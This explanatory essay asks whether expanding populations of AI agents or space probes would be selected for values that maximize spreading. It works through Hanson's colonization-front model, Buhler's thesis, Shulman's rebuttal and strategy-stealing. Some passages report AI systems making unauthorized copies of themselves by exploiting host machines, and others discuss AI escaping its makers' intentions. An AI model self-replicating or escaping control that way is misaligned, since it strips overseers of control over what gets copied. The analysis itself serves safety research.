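# Does expansion select AI agents for values that maximize spreading?

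## What an expanding front is and why it is asked about AI

Cane toads have been spreading across tropical Australia since the 1930s, and the invasion has sped up. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, attribute the acceleration to changes in the toads themselves, whose daily travel at the leading edge rose three- to tenfold over 75 years. Something similar might happen to the goals of AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own over many steps. If many such agents expand at once, into markets and data centers now or toward other stars later, most of the new territory may end up occupied by agents whose only goal is to spread. Economists, philosophers and biologists disagree about whether expansion would select for such goals.

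The *front* of an expanding population is its leading edge, where unoccupied territory or resources begin. The *core* is the long-settled region behind it, where density is high and fairly steady. *Dispersal* is the movement of individuals or their offspring away from where they originated.

A front is rarely a neat line. *Living on the Edge* (Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues, 2026), a review of invasion biology, describes some fronts that advance as a smooth wave, some that consist of scattered colonies, and others that form when separate introductions grow until they meet. Fronts are also temporary. As the population at the front grows, that area becomes part of the core and the front moves elsewhere. By contrast, at the ordinary limit of a species' range, cold, drought or competitors usually keep the population roughly in place.

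### What happens at a front

Three processes can change a population at its front, often at the same time. *Spatial sorting* is the build-up of fast dispersers at the front because only they get there, regardless of how well they survive or reproduce. Suppose a generation sets out from one place, and its members travel different distances, partly for genetic reasons. Some reach the edge through speed, others through stamina or by keeping to a straight line. They breed with one another because the slower ones are far behind, and some of their offspring combine one parent's speed with the other's stamina. These offspring start the next round of spread. Shine and colleagues compare the process to a rowing race in which boats that are close together swap crew at intervals. The leading boats exchange good rowers with each other, and some of the new crews are better than any of the original ones.

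Shine and colleagues tested whether sorting alone could do this by simulating a population in which dispersal genes had no effect on the number of offspring. They found no net selection on dispersal after 500 generations without expansion, but after 100 generations of expansion, genes for high dispersal were common at the front. Dispersal can decline in the core, because fast dispersers leave and slow ones stay to breed.

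Natural selection also works differently at a front. Because there are few neighbors and plenty of food, a lineage gains much more from growing and breeding fast than from competing well in a crowd. Haubrock and colleagues cite fish at invasion fronts that grow quickly, mature early and put great effort into reproduction. But fast breeding and fast travel don't always go together. In the cane toad, the changes in body shape that sped up the invasion also lowered fertility at the front.

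The remaining process is *gene surfing*, in which a gene variant becomes common over a wide area by luck, because its carriers happened to be at the front. *The Rate of Beneficial Mutations Surfing on the Wave* describes how this works. Only the few pioneers have access to empty space. Their offspring can stay near the advancing tip just by random movement, so they too find plenty of resources, and whatever variants they carry move forward with the wave. Mildly harmful mutations can spread the same way. They accumulate because few founders start each new settlement, and biologists call the resulting burden *expansion load*. *Evolution of reproductive life‐history and dispersal traits during the range expansion* points out that this load can lower reproduction at the edge, where selection at low density would raise it. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether reproduction there will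 rise or fall.

As with gene surfing, a goal could become common among AI agents because the first ones to spread happened to have it. Finding the same goal throughout a large, expanded population would therefore not show that the goal had helped the agents expand.

### The conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and this success is heritable, so parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do too. For AI agents, the conditions are variation, some agents leaving more copies than others, and inheritance.

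Nothing in the list requires genes, and Lewontin noted that inheritance could just as well be cultural. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under natural selection if one divides faster than the other. This matters at a front, where resources may be abundant and the only competition may be to reach them sooner.

Biological terms carry over to AI fairly directly. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which models the evolution of AI agents, matches offspring to modified models or agents, and reproductive success to the evaluation that decides which candidates to keep. It also includes Lamarckian inheritance, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned.

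Lewontin's conditions are more a guide than a strict test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry collects counterexamples, including a population whose two types leave the same number of offspring on average, but one type takes half as long to do so. The population evolves even though it doesn't meet the conditions, which require the types to differ in offspring number.

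The philosopher Samir Okasha identified another gap, which bears on goals. Even if agents with some goal leave more copies than others do, and copies on average resemble their parents, the goal may still not spread if the agents that multiply most are the ones whose copies turn out differently. Okasha combines the two requirements into one. If *w* is the number of copies an agent leaves and *z′* is the average strength of the goal among those copies, selection produces a response in favor of the goal only if Cov(*w*, *z′*) > 0. This means that the agents that multiply most must tend to be those whose copies hold the goal most strongly. Showing that expansionist agents multiply and that copying is usually faithful is therefore not enough.

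Spatial sorting needs variation and inheritance but no difference in reproductive success, which is why Shine and colleagues prefer to treat it as a separate process from natural selection. It is more limited in software agents that copy themselves without mating, because they can't combine traits for speed from different lineages. Sorting can bring the fastest existing version to the edge, but producing a faster one requires new variation from copying errors, further training or deliberate redesign.

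### Expansion as a means and as an end

All this biology is about traits such as leg length, but the worry about AI is about goals, and much of the dispute is over whether selection shapes those too.

Agents often have reason to expand as a means to other goals. An agent that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to make paperclips can both use more resources. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler, 2023) describes spreading as "a convergent instrumental goal", one that agents with very different aims have reason to adopt. *Dispersal-maximizing values*, by contrast, treat spreading or copying oneself as an end. The extreme case is called *locust values*, which consist only in growing and consuming resources as fast as possible.

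While the front is moving, an outside observer might not be able to tell a locust from a patient paperclip maker, because both take what they can and keep expanding. Their histories look alike for a long time and diverge only when there is nothing left to take or no hope of catching up with the edge. The paperclip maker then starts making paperclips, while the locust has no other use for what it holds, so they leave very different worlds behind.

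Selection acts on what agents do, so it can favor one goal over another only if the goals lead to different behavior or success. If every agent at the front spreads as hard as it can, whatever its final goal, the mix of goals should stay roughly the same, apart from luck. The mix will shift if some agents refuse tactics that work, or if agents with goals other than expansion are slowed by a *payload*, meaning anything they carry or hold back for purposes other than further expansion. In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the possibility of a more gradual shift, in which an agent that begins to value power or growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage. If so, competition would push goals step by step toward the locust end.

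### Space and the economy

In most of this literature, expansion through space means probes that copy themselves. Later writers start from the model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson. In this model, a *seed*, or probe, lands at an *oasis*, a resource-rich site such as a star, and founds a colony that launches more seeds. Given the distances involved, it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an oasis that no one has reached, so the first seed to land gets it.

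Economic expansion means AI agents moving into markets and computing capacity that such agents did not use before. Hanson already had this kind of expansion in mind, giving the example of "companies colonizing spaces of possible concepts and designs". The fit with biology is looser here. Computing capacity has owners, who can turn an agent off or rent the machines to someone else. A copy from the core can also start work at the edge almost at once, without crossing the ground in between, so arrival by itself sorts agents much less than it sorts toads. How often people, or the agents themselves, choose to make another copy matters more. Copying is also fast, and an economy could run through many generations of agents before a single probe reached another star.

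### How the question arose

Hanson credited the starting idea to a comment by the computer scientist Carl Feynman that a selection effect might determine how colonists at a frontier eventually behave. The context was the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where astronomers such as Carl Sagan and William Newman had argued that only peaceable societies would last long enough to colonize much of the galaxy. Hanson wanted something firmer than such intuitive guesses about alien societies, and the selection effect offered a way to avoid them. When announcing the paper in March 1998, Hanson wrote that only colonists whose strategies achieve the maximum sustainable average speed would tend to stay near the leading edge.

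The argument assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that no one enforces property rights in unclaimed oases. Hanson did not present these as the only reasonable assumptions. A decade later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

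In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term future, compared "Locusts", which only want to spread, with "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives. He argued that the Eudaimonians would expand almost as well. In 2023 Buhler discussed both sides of the question and named the general claim that expansion selects for values that favor spreading the Grabby Values Selection Thesis. Buhler expected selection among agents within a civilization to matter far more than selection among civilizations, unless the goals guiding a civilization or AI system stop changing early on (*value lock-in*). Buhler called the thesis trivially true but was unsure how much it mattered. That seems about right, because the argument establishes the direction of the effect but not its size.

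Carlsmith took up the subject in a 2025 talk, out of a broader worry about whether good values can survive competition. He treats locusts as a hard case for the *strategy-stealing assumption*, the claim that agents with any goals can copy the most competitive strategy, so their goals don't put them at a disadvantage. In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends.

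### Where the positions part

Few people dispute that an expanding front can select for whatever expands best. How strongly it does so depends partly on the number of generations. *Space races*, a study of fast settlement of the universe, contrasts Hanson's short hops between oases, which allow many generations and so more evolution, with long-range colonization in few generations. A reader who replied to Buhler guessed that selection within our own civilization is fairly weak, because strong selection would need many diverse agents competing over a long period.

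A second disagreement is about how much other goals slow an agent's expansion. If holding another goal barely slows an agent, locusts have almost no advantage over it. Carlsmith imagines locusts burning a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. An agent with any other use for the galaxy would not want to do that. How much speed an agent could gain this way depends partly on physics.

Selection also depends on whether AI goals vary and pass from one agent to the next. Exact digital copying would preserve goals perfectly but add no new variation. But developers also retrain and modify agents, which may or may not preserve their goals.

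The sharpest current dispute is over who controls copying. In *blind selection* no one chooses which variants multiply, while in *directed breeding* people set the criteria and control reproduction, as they do with dogs. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), argues that evolution does not by itself make AI selfish or dangerous. He says the outcome depends on which traits selection rewards and on whether people decide what gets copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, do not think human control is secure, citing AI systems that have already made unauthorized copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the machines that hosted them.

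## The case that expansion rewards whoever expands fastest

After a long expansion, whoever is at the edge must come from a line that kept up with the fastest. Hanson (1998) models how such colonists would behave, and later arguments about colonists' values rely on his model.

Earlier models of galactic settlement came from population biology. Their results depended heavily on the modeler's guesses about how fast colonists would emigrate. Modelers who assumed easy travel and steady population growth concluded that advanced civilizations must be rare, since none have reached Earth, while those who assumed slow travel and small populations could allow for a galaxy full of civilizations that had never come near us. Hanson instead let the colonists choose how to behave and asked which choices could persist at the frontier of settlement.

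### Seeds, oases and growth per generation

In the model, seeds land at oases and start colonies there. The oases are all alike, and technology no longer improves. Each seed must commit to one target without knowing for certain whether it is free, and if it is taken, the seed is too weak to try another.

The model needs only a few quantities:

- *R* is the stock of resources that a colony can spend on seeds, once it has paid for the launching equipment. It grows with time at the oasis.
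- *C* is the cost of one more seed. Faster seeds cost more, and so do harder ones, meaning seeds better able to survive dust, cosmic rays and their own breakdowns.
- *A* is the number of seeds that have to set out for one to arrive, on average. It rises with distance.
- *x* is the length of a hop, *v* is the speed of flight, and *T* is the time from one landing to the next.

The flight takes *x*/*v* years, which leaves *T* − *x*/*v* years for the colony to settle in and grow. By then it can afford *R*/*C* seeds, and one in *A* of them gets through. The number that arrive is therefore

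*G* = *R*(*T* − *x*/*v*) / (*C*·*A*)

where *R*(*T* − *x*/*v*) means the resources available after that many years. Hanson calls *G* generational growth. If *G* is 3, each colony at the edge gives rise to three more in the next generation.

A colony that waits longer before launching its seeds can build more of them but loses time. Longer hops cover more distance, but fewer seeds survive them. Making each seed faster or better armored leaves fewer resources for building more seeds. The question is which combination of these choices a colonist at the edge will end up making.

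### Why a stable front moves at top speed

At the edge, every oasis ahead is free, so every seed that survives the flight can settle. Suppose the colonists there double in number every generation (*G* = 2). Some of them could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, lose more seeds as a result, and still replace themselves. Those colonists would pull ahead, and their descendants would soon make up the edge. This can repeat until *G* falls to 1, when nobody can go faster without dying out.

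A stable front is therefore one where colonists have chosen hop length, timing, seed speed and hardness so as to

maximize *x*/*T* subject to *G* ≥ 1.

The ratio *x*/*T* is the distance gained per year, including years spent at an oasis. At the maximum ratio, *G* is exactly 1, meaning that an average of one seed from each oasis founds a new colony, however many seeds leave.

This is an odd result for a theory about who takes over the universe, because the winners do not multiply at the front. They use all their spare fertility to move faster, and their numbers grow farther back. In Hanson's solution for a front that has settled into a steady wave, each generation behind the edge is larger than the one before it and farther from the edge.

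The model also implies a rule for when to leave. If every light-year of travel kills the same fraction of seeds, a colony should launch when ln(*N*)/*s* peaks, where *N* is the number of seeds it has the resources to send and *s* is the number of years since landing. The colony gains by waiting until its current growth rate drops to ln(*N*)/*s*, which happens at that peak, so it should never launch while its growth rate is still rising. Hanson applied this rule to our descendants. If the first colonists behave roughly as front colonists do, they will not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here slows, which would reverse the long historical trend toward faster growth.

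Hardness matters a great deal on a dangerous trip. Suppose only one plain seed in a trillion survives. Halving the death rate per light-year raises the odds to their square root, one in a million, and halving it again raises them to one in a thousand. So a trillion plain seeds deliver as many arrivals as a million seeds with half the death rate, or a thousand with a quarter of it. A colony that would otherwise send the trillion should be willing to spend up to a million times the resources per seed for the first improvement. Selection at such a front would favor a few well-armored probes over a huge number of plain ones, if engineers can harden seeds with anything like that increase in resources.

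### An example with numbers

The following figures are purely illustrative. A colony launches a million seeds 500 years after landing. They fly at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1*c*), and the share still working falls by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every 2 light-years. For one seed to arrive, the colony should aim for the distance at which one in a million survives:

*x* = 2 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 27.6 light-years

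The flight takes 276 years, so a full generation lasts about 776 years. The front advances at 27.6/776, or about 0.0356*c*, a little over a third of the seeds' speed.

Under the launch rule, 500 years is the right wait only if the colony's growth has slowed to about 2.8 percent a year by then. Suppose the colony grew at 4 percent a year in the century before the launch and would grow at only 1 percent a year in the century after. The table compares three launch dates.

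| Launch after landing | Seeds | Hop | Speed of advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 years | about 18,000 | 19.6 light-years | 0.0329*c* |
| 500 years | 1 million | 27.6 light-years | 0.0356*c* |
| 600 years | about 2.7 million | 29.6 light-years | 0.0331*c* |

Being a century early or late reduces the speed by about 7 percent. At these speeds, a line of colonists would take about 2.8 million years and 3,600 generations to travel 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of our galaxy. A line 7 percent slower would by then be about 7,000 light-years behind.

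Smaller differences take longer to matter. A line with a 1 percent advantage gains one hop on its rivals every hundred generations, or about 78,000 years. Luck in launches and landings would hide such a small lead for a long time, and the lead would never matter if descendants drifted away from whatever gave their ancestors the advantage.

### Life on such a front

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson tried to describe the lives of colonists near the frontier of space settlement a million years from now. He expected their lives to be about as hard as those of most wild animals, or of most people in history who lived at subsistence level. Colonists would use few resources on luxuries, such as building mansions or calculating more digits of pi, because the same resources could speed up growth or produce a better seed to send onward. They would use up each oasis of resources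 without caring what state it was in after their seeds had left.

Hanson thought the colonists could still find value and happiness in such lives, having never known anything else. They would all behave much alike, since only a narrow range of strategies comes close to the top speed. But differences too small for us to notice might matter enormously to them. Hanson imagined groups that tie their identities to such differences and obsess over whether a neighbor succeeded through luck or quality.

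Colonists' behavior would also depend on what lay ahead. Useful oases probably thin out beyond the galaxy's edge faster than the dangers of travel do, so colonists nearing the edge would slow down, stay longer at each oasis and build up reserves. They would prize dwarf galaxies as places to restock.

Most colonists would gradually fall behind the leading edge through bad luck. The best oases behind the edge are gone, and a seed may arrive to find its target occupied. Colonists there would compensate by staying longer and launching more seeds on slower, shorter trips, which would put them further behind. They would also prefer a small chance of a very high speed to a reliable middling one, because nothing else could get them back to the edge.

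Even a very intense race to expand might favor close cooperation on a local scale. Hanson suggested that related colonists along one path of expansion could form a "thread", keeping out predators and strangers and making sure that no two of their seeds went to the same oasis. Threads that did this well would slowly take up more of the front.

The fastest colonists would not necessarily keep everything they passed through either. They would skip resources that support only slow growth, and a second, slower wave of colonists with quite different preferences could use them later. In the 1998 paper, Hanson calculated that a second wave from the same origin would reach less than half the volume of the first if it moved at less than 79 percent of the speed, because volume grows with the cube of distance. A wave only slightly slower than the first would reach most of the same space. Hanson called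 his neglect of slower waves perhaps the most serious gap in the analysis, and it matters here because the argument is about who holds most of the territory. The model is much more useful for predicting who leads the expansion than for predicting who owns the territory behind it, because colonists who stop expanding and settle would also affect who owns it.

### What the argument assumes

Hanson reduced the case for an evolutionary approach to three requirements. Personalities must be stable enough from one generation to the next, and there must be enough generations and enough variety among colonists. The 2008 chapter gives no figures for these thresholds.

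The argument depends on several physical assumptions. No seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. If one could, a civilization could settle a vast region in a single generation, and selection would have almost no effect. Stopping often must be the fastest way to travel far. Technology must have matured and spread to everyone, or a late starter with better ships could overtake the whole front. Oases must gain little from trading or working with their neighbors, since such gains would help the crowded core compete with the thinly settled edge. Hanson pointed out that people well behind recent human frontiers have competed successfully with those on them, thanks to economies of scale that he assumed away for space.

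That last assumption is the one most likely to fail when agents expand through a market instead of a galaxy. A large, established AI company has cheaper computing, more data and more customers than a newcomer, and can often move into a new business faster than the pioneers can expand it. Whether the pioneers' traits prevail then depends on who supplies the agents, the pioneers or the incumbents.

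The argument also requires that no one coordinates to enforce claims to empty oases or to hold colonists to a common pace. Hanson thought such coordination would be possible for a while, since a rich and fast-growing center could overrun early deviants. He thought the center would lose this influence once its growth slowed and enough varied colonists had got far enough away. In *Will Design Escape Selection?* (2022), he still doubted that deliberate planning could replace competition for good, arguing that overturning the outcomes of competition is hard in practice and that large designed systems tend to rot.

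Hanson saw at least a 5 percent chance that all his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. On those figures alone, the expected share of descendants living this way could be as low as a quarter of one percent. He still thought the analysis worth having as a clear baseline for comparing other futures, and said he was neither recommending this one nor warning against it.

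### From fast behavior to expansionist values

The model's results about the edge concern only behavior. The condition for a stable front depends on hop length, timing, seed speed and hardness, but not on why a colonist chose them. Two colonies that launch identical seeds on the same day are identical in the model, even if one belongs to locusts and the other to patient paperclip makers. The model's assumptions imply that slower behavior disappears from the edge.

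Hanson makes the step to values in the conclusion of the 1998 paper, where he writes that selection should make colonists at the edge "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". The paper's formal notion of preference is narrow. To work out what colonists do once they fall behind, Hanson gives them a function *U*, the value to them of landing a seed at a particular place and time. The value of landing here is the number of daughter colonies a seed can expect to found at the next stop, multiplied by the value of landing there. *U* therefore ranks places for a colonist's descendants to be. The equations would be the same whether the colonist held that ranking as a final goal or as a plan for getting enough oases to do something else with.

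The model also doesn't include competition between different goals. Hanson assumes that selection has already finished and that all colonies share the same preferences and technology, then calculates what those preferences must be like for the pattern to last. This method is standard and reasonable in economics, but it describes where selection would end up if it worked. It can't show how quickly selection would get there or how many kinds of goal would survive along the way.

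In the 2008 chapter, Hanson uses "personalities" to cover strategies, goals, plans and other tendencies, which obscures the differences between them. Near the end, though, he asks what the colonists would inherit. They might inherit fixed habits, such as launching a certain number of years after landing or building seeds of a certain hardness. Selection would then tune the average habit well, but colonists would adapt badly to crowding or to a change in the supply of oases. Alternatively, some colonists might inherit a desire to win the race above all else, and work out the best behavior for each situation themselves. Hanson thought one or two such colonists at the start would suffice, given enough generations.

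There is a good argument that expansion selects for something more like a goal than a habit. An expanding frontier crosses both rich and poor regions, and a lineage of agents that calculates how best to spread will beat one that repeats what worked for its ancestors. This supports selection for colonists that treat the race as worth winning for now, but it doesn't show that they must want to win for its own sake. A patient agent whose final goal was to make paperclips would calculate in the same way, because spreading first would let it make more paperclips later.

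So the model shows that expansion selects against goals that would at some point lead a colonist at the edge to slow down. A colonist that wants to preserve untouched planets, enjoy the place it has already settled, or think for a thousand years before going on will not stay at the edge for long. The model shows no selection among goals that never lead a colonist to slow down during the race. The size of each group depends on how much caring about something else hinders an agent's expansion.

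### Buhler's thesis

Buhler's (2023) sequence of posts, *What values will control the Future?*, extended the idea from the physics of seeds to the values of powerful civilizations. The central post, *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, contrasts agents who value spreading for its own sake with agents who would hate to cause "space pollution". The latter will colonize less, or less efficiently. All else equal, then, the civilizations or AI systems that control the most resources should tend to have values that favor expansion.

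This claim is weaker than Hanson's and easier to defend, because it doesn't require the front to reach its maximum speed or any particular kind of spacecraft.

Buhler argues that this selection could occur both within and between civilizations. Within a civilization, agents with expansionist values come to control more resources than their neighbors. Between civilizations, those with expansionist values gain more territory. Buhler has good reason to expect a stronger effect within a civilization, because agents there can copy, compete with and replace one another many times. Civilizations may start far apart, meet only after most of the territory is taken, and leave no offspring in the usual sense.

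Buhler also gives two reasons to expect stronger selection within a civilization than intuition suggests. The first is that very capable AI could make selection much faster. The second is that people today are unusually free to believe and value almost anything, a condition Hanson calls the "Dream Time". Agents struggling to keep their place in a civilization built around colonization would not have that freedom. Buhler draws some bleak conclusions from this, including that the most powerful civilizations will not care much about suffering.

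That conclusion depends on how many routes lead to the highest level of technology, as one reader's comment on the post helps show. Suppose that reaching that level requires covering half of one's planets with computer chips. A civilization that finds this abhorrent will refuse, and others will overtake it. The commenter's more realistic example is a technology that requires running programs that suffer. A civilization with scruples about one route will lose little if there are many others, but it will be overtaken if there are none. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so we can infer little from the thesis about any particular value without knowing what that value would prevent its holders from doing.

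Another commenter objected that if civilizations learn to use small black holes for propulsion, even slightly expansionist ones could travel at nearly the speed of light, about as fast as the most fanatical. This would weaken selection between civilizations but, judging from Hanson's model, wouldn't remove it, because colonies spend much of each generation growing at the oasis. In the example above, seeds that flew at almost the speed of light and survived just as well would still give a front speed of only about 0.052*c*, because each colony would still wait 500 years before launching. Colonists who were willing to shorten that wait by stripping the oasis faster would keep an advantage. Differences in speed would nearly vanish only if seeds could also travel so far in one flight that the wait was short compared with the flight.

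### Whether there are enough competitors

The most direct challenge to Buhler came from the reader who doubted that our civilization has enough diverse competitors for strong selection. The reader cited the contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. To the reader, the people seeking to control AGI seemed more power-hungry than average, but not drastically so, and even that difference could reverse if, say, the US government nationalized the projects. The reader admitted that this was only one example.

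Buhler replied with a scenario in which an advanced AI remains under the control of its creators, who disagree about expansion. "Pure grabbers" want to expand whatever happens, while "safe grabbers" want to expand only if they can do it safely. If the two groups race separately, the pure grabbers should win, all else equal, much as an AI company that cares only about capabilities should beat one that also spends on safety. If the safe grabbers instead join the other group's projects to make them more careful, they slow those projects down and are gradually pushed out, except for those who don't insist very hard on safety. Buhler added that we should expect weak selection today because the race into space has not started.

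The reply shows how selection could work without births or deaths, since the safe grabbers lose influence by being left out of projects. It doesn't show that the contest would last long enough, or have enough contestants, to matter. With two groups and one race, the outcome could easily depend on who started with more money. Buhler also had to assume a rather specific situation, in which the AI's values are not yet fixed and it keeps obeying people who disagree with one another.

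Hanson's requirements of stability, generations and variety amount to the same demand as the reader's objection. Interstellar expansion could provide enough generations, since the front in the illustrative example would go through nearly 1,300 in a million years. Variety is harder to guarantee. If a single project launches the first seeds and every copy keeps the same goals, the front will be only as expansionist as that project was, however far it travels. If a few projects launch rival seeds with different goals, the most expansionist should come to dominate the edge.

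Another commenter expected much of the variety in goals to come from AI. Evolution and culture will already have shaped any species that reaches space, but AI systems that escape their makers' intentions could have goals that vary far more widely than those of the species that built them. Selection between civilizations would then have more variation to act on. Selection within a civilization would too, but only if several such systems with different goals escaped at about the same time.

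## The case that agents with other goals can expand just as fast

Having a goal other than expansion slows an agent down only if it diverts time or resources from expanding. Shulman argued in 2012 that it need divert almost none. Eudaimonians, who want a universe full of happy lives, can at first behave just like Locusts, who value only expansion. They expand at close to top speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then use their resources to produce those lives.

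### What the instructions weigh

Any probe that can found a colony has to carry a lot of information, whatever its makers want. It needs an AI system's program, star charts and a library of technology, which Shulman thought might take up many exabytes. Instructions for what to do after the race might add a billionth to that, or one gigabyte (about a thousand books) per exabyte. They could also be very short, since they could just tell the probe to obey later orders from behind the front.

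Data weighs little compared with a probe's engines, fuel, shielding and building equipment. Shulman therefore estimated the loss of speed at about one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars would affect arrival times far more.

The estimate holds even for very small probes. In *Eternity in six hours*, a study of travel between galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) assumed that a machine able to copy itself from local materials could weigh 30 grams. At the density at which DNA stores data, an exabyte weighs about a hundredth of a gram. A billionth more data would increase the machine's weight by less than a trillionth.

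Hanson largely agreed in a comment on Shulman's post. He accepted that patient colonists who start with a large share of the front could end up with a large share of whatever resources remain unburned, but he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The instructions must also survive repeated copying, which error-correcting codes make much easier for machines than for animals.

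### What it costs to hold something back

Instructions take fewer resources to carry than any other payload. Some colonists will want more, such as leaving a settlement at every oasis or keeping part of each oasis intact. The illustrative front described earlier, where each colony waits 500 years and then launches a million seeds at a tenth of the speed of light, gives a rough idea of how much these goals would slow expansion.

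Suppose each colony keeps half its resources for something else. It can then launch only 500,000 seeds, and for one of them to arrive it must aim for

*x* = 2 × ln(500,000) ≈ 26.2 light-years

instead of 27.6. The hop is 5 percent shorter, but the flight also takes 14 years less, which makes up for part of the loss. The front moves at 26.2/762, or about 0.0344*c*, instead of 0.0356*c*. The colonists have given up half of everything they own and lost 3.3 percent of their speed.

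| Share of resources held back | Loss of speed | Distance behind when the leaders have crossed 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.000005 percent | 0.005 light-years |
| 1 percent | 0.05 percent | 47 light-years |
| Half | 3.3 percent | 3,300 light-years |
| 99 percent | 24 percent | 24,000 light-years |

The loss is small because hop length depends on the logarithm of the number of seeds. Halving the number of seeds always shortens the hop by about 1.4 light-years, so the last half of the budget adds very little distance.

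Even so, 3,300 light-years is about 120 hops, and colonists that far back are effectively no longer at the front. Selection would remove them within one galaxy. Colonists who hold back a millionth would be less than a five-thousandth of a hop behind, or about seven weeks late after a journey of 2.8 million years. Selection could not separate them from colonists who were slightly unlucky. Colonists who hold back 1 percent would be less than two hops behind after 3,600 generations, a gap that luck could also easily mask.

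These losses would be larger at a front where colonies launch few seeds. If each colony launched 100 seeds instead of a million, with everything else the same, holding back half would mean a 13 percent loss. Dangerous routes may produce fronts like this because they favor launching a few well-armored probes.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the idea behind Shulman's argument in general terms in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system with unwanted goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can follow a matching strategy and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning power that they can later use for whatever they want.

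The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. The second player in such a game can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

If the assumption holds, expansion will roughly preserve each goal's initial share of resources. For example, if people who want flourishing lives own a third of the resources when expansion begins, they will end up with about a third of the universe.

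In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai, who often writes on AI alignment, objected that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that they can leave the strategy to an AI system, telling it to gather flexible influence and keep that influence under their control, much as Shulman's probes could gather resources and wait for orders. This works only if the AI systems do as they are told, which Christiano did not take for granted.

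Christiano also allowed that AI systems might gain an advantage by caring more than people do about the distant future, but thought this would happen only once. This matters for selection because a one-time advantage changes the starting shares, while one that recurs at every stop, like the 3.3 percent in the table, keeps growing with distance.

### How far there is to go

Shulman's other main argument was that civilizations can expand only a finite distance. If the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart and the Eudaimonians are slower by one part in a trillion, the gap makes no difference after 10 billion light-years. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Locusts would have surrounded them and taken nearly everything beyond. If expansion could continue forever, any speed penalty would eventually let the Locusts do this.

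Anyone starting from Earth can reach only a finite part of the universe, because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, put the radius of that part at 16.5 billion light-years and the number of galaxies in it at about 20 billion. Even light that leaves today will never reach anything farther away. Travelers with a top speed of a tenth that of light could reach only a tenth of the distance, and so a thousandth of the matter.

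Such a limit exists only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). The standard model of cosmology predicts that it will. Ord based the figures on that model but noted some evidence against it. If the acceleration stopped, the race might never end, and Shulman's trillionth could matter after all.

Because agents can reach only a finite distance, a small head start can make up for a speed penalty, but only a very small one. Over 16.5 billion light-years, a head start of 10 light-years makes up for a penalty of about one part in 1.6 billion. A penalty of 1 percent would leave the slower side 165 million light-years behind. The limit therefore helps agents whose other goals barely slow them down, but not agents that hold back a large share of their resources at every stop.

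### Crossing the universe in two or three steps

The disadvantages in the table build up because a front that advances in short hops goes through thousands of generations. Armstrong and Sandberg proposed launching probes from one place directly at every galaxy within reach. Short hops are unnecessary because a probe coasting through nearly empty space needs no more energy to reach a distant galaxy than a near one, only more time.

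Their plan starts with machines that take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. Because each new collector powers further digging, this would take about 31 years. Electromagnetic guns or lasers would then launch the probes, which would carry only enough fuel to slow down on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg compared three types of rocket for slowing down:

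| Rocket | Launch speed | Bright galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 percent of light speed | 116 million |
| Fusion | 80 percent of light speed | 762 million |
| Antimatter | 99 percent of light speed | 4.1 billion |

Even the fusion version, which needs the most energy, would use only six hours of the sun's output. If each self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tons instead of 30 grams, the same launches would use about 11,400 years of the sun's output, which is still very little on a cosmic scale.

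On arrival, each probe would build its own launchers and send copies to nearly every star in its galaxy. Two or three generations would be enough to settle almost every star within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg applied this to Hanson's argument, reasoning that with so few generations, colonists have little opportunity to evolve toward rapid, wasteful expansion, and a civilization can more easily keep its colonies to one set of goals.

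Probes have some reason to stop along the way, because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. *Space races* calculates that, for probes launched at half the speed of light, stopping every billion years to speed up again extends their range by 86 percent, which makes the reachable volume more than six times as large. But a journey of 60 billion years, long enough to reach 90 percent of the available galaxies by Ord's estimate, would involve only about 60 such stops, compared with the 3,600 generations the illustrative front needs to cross a single galaxy.

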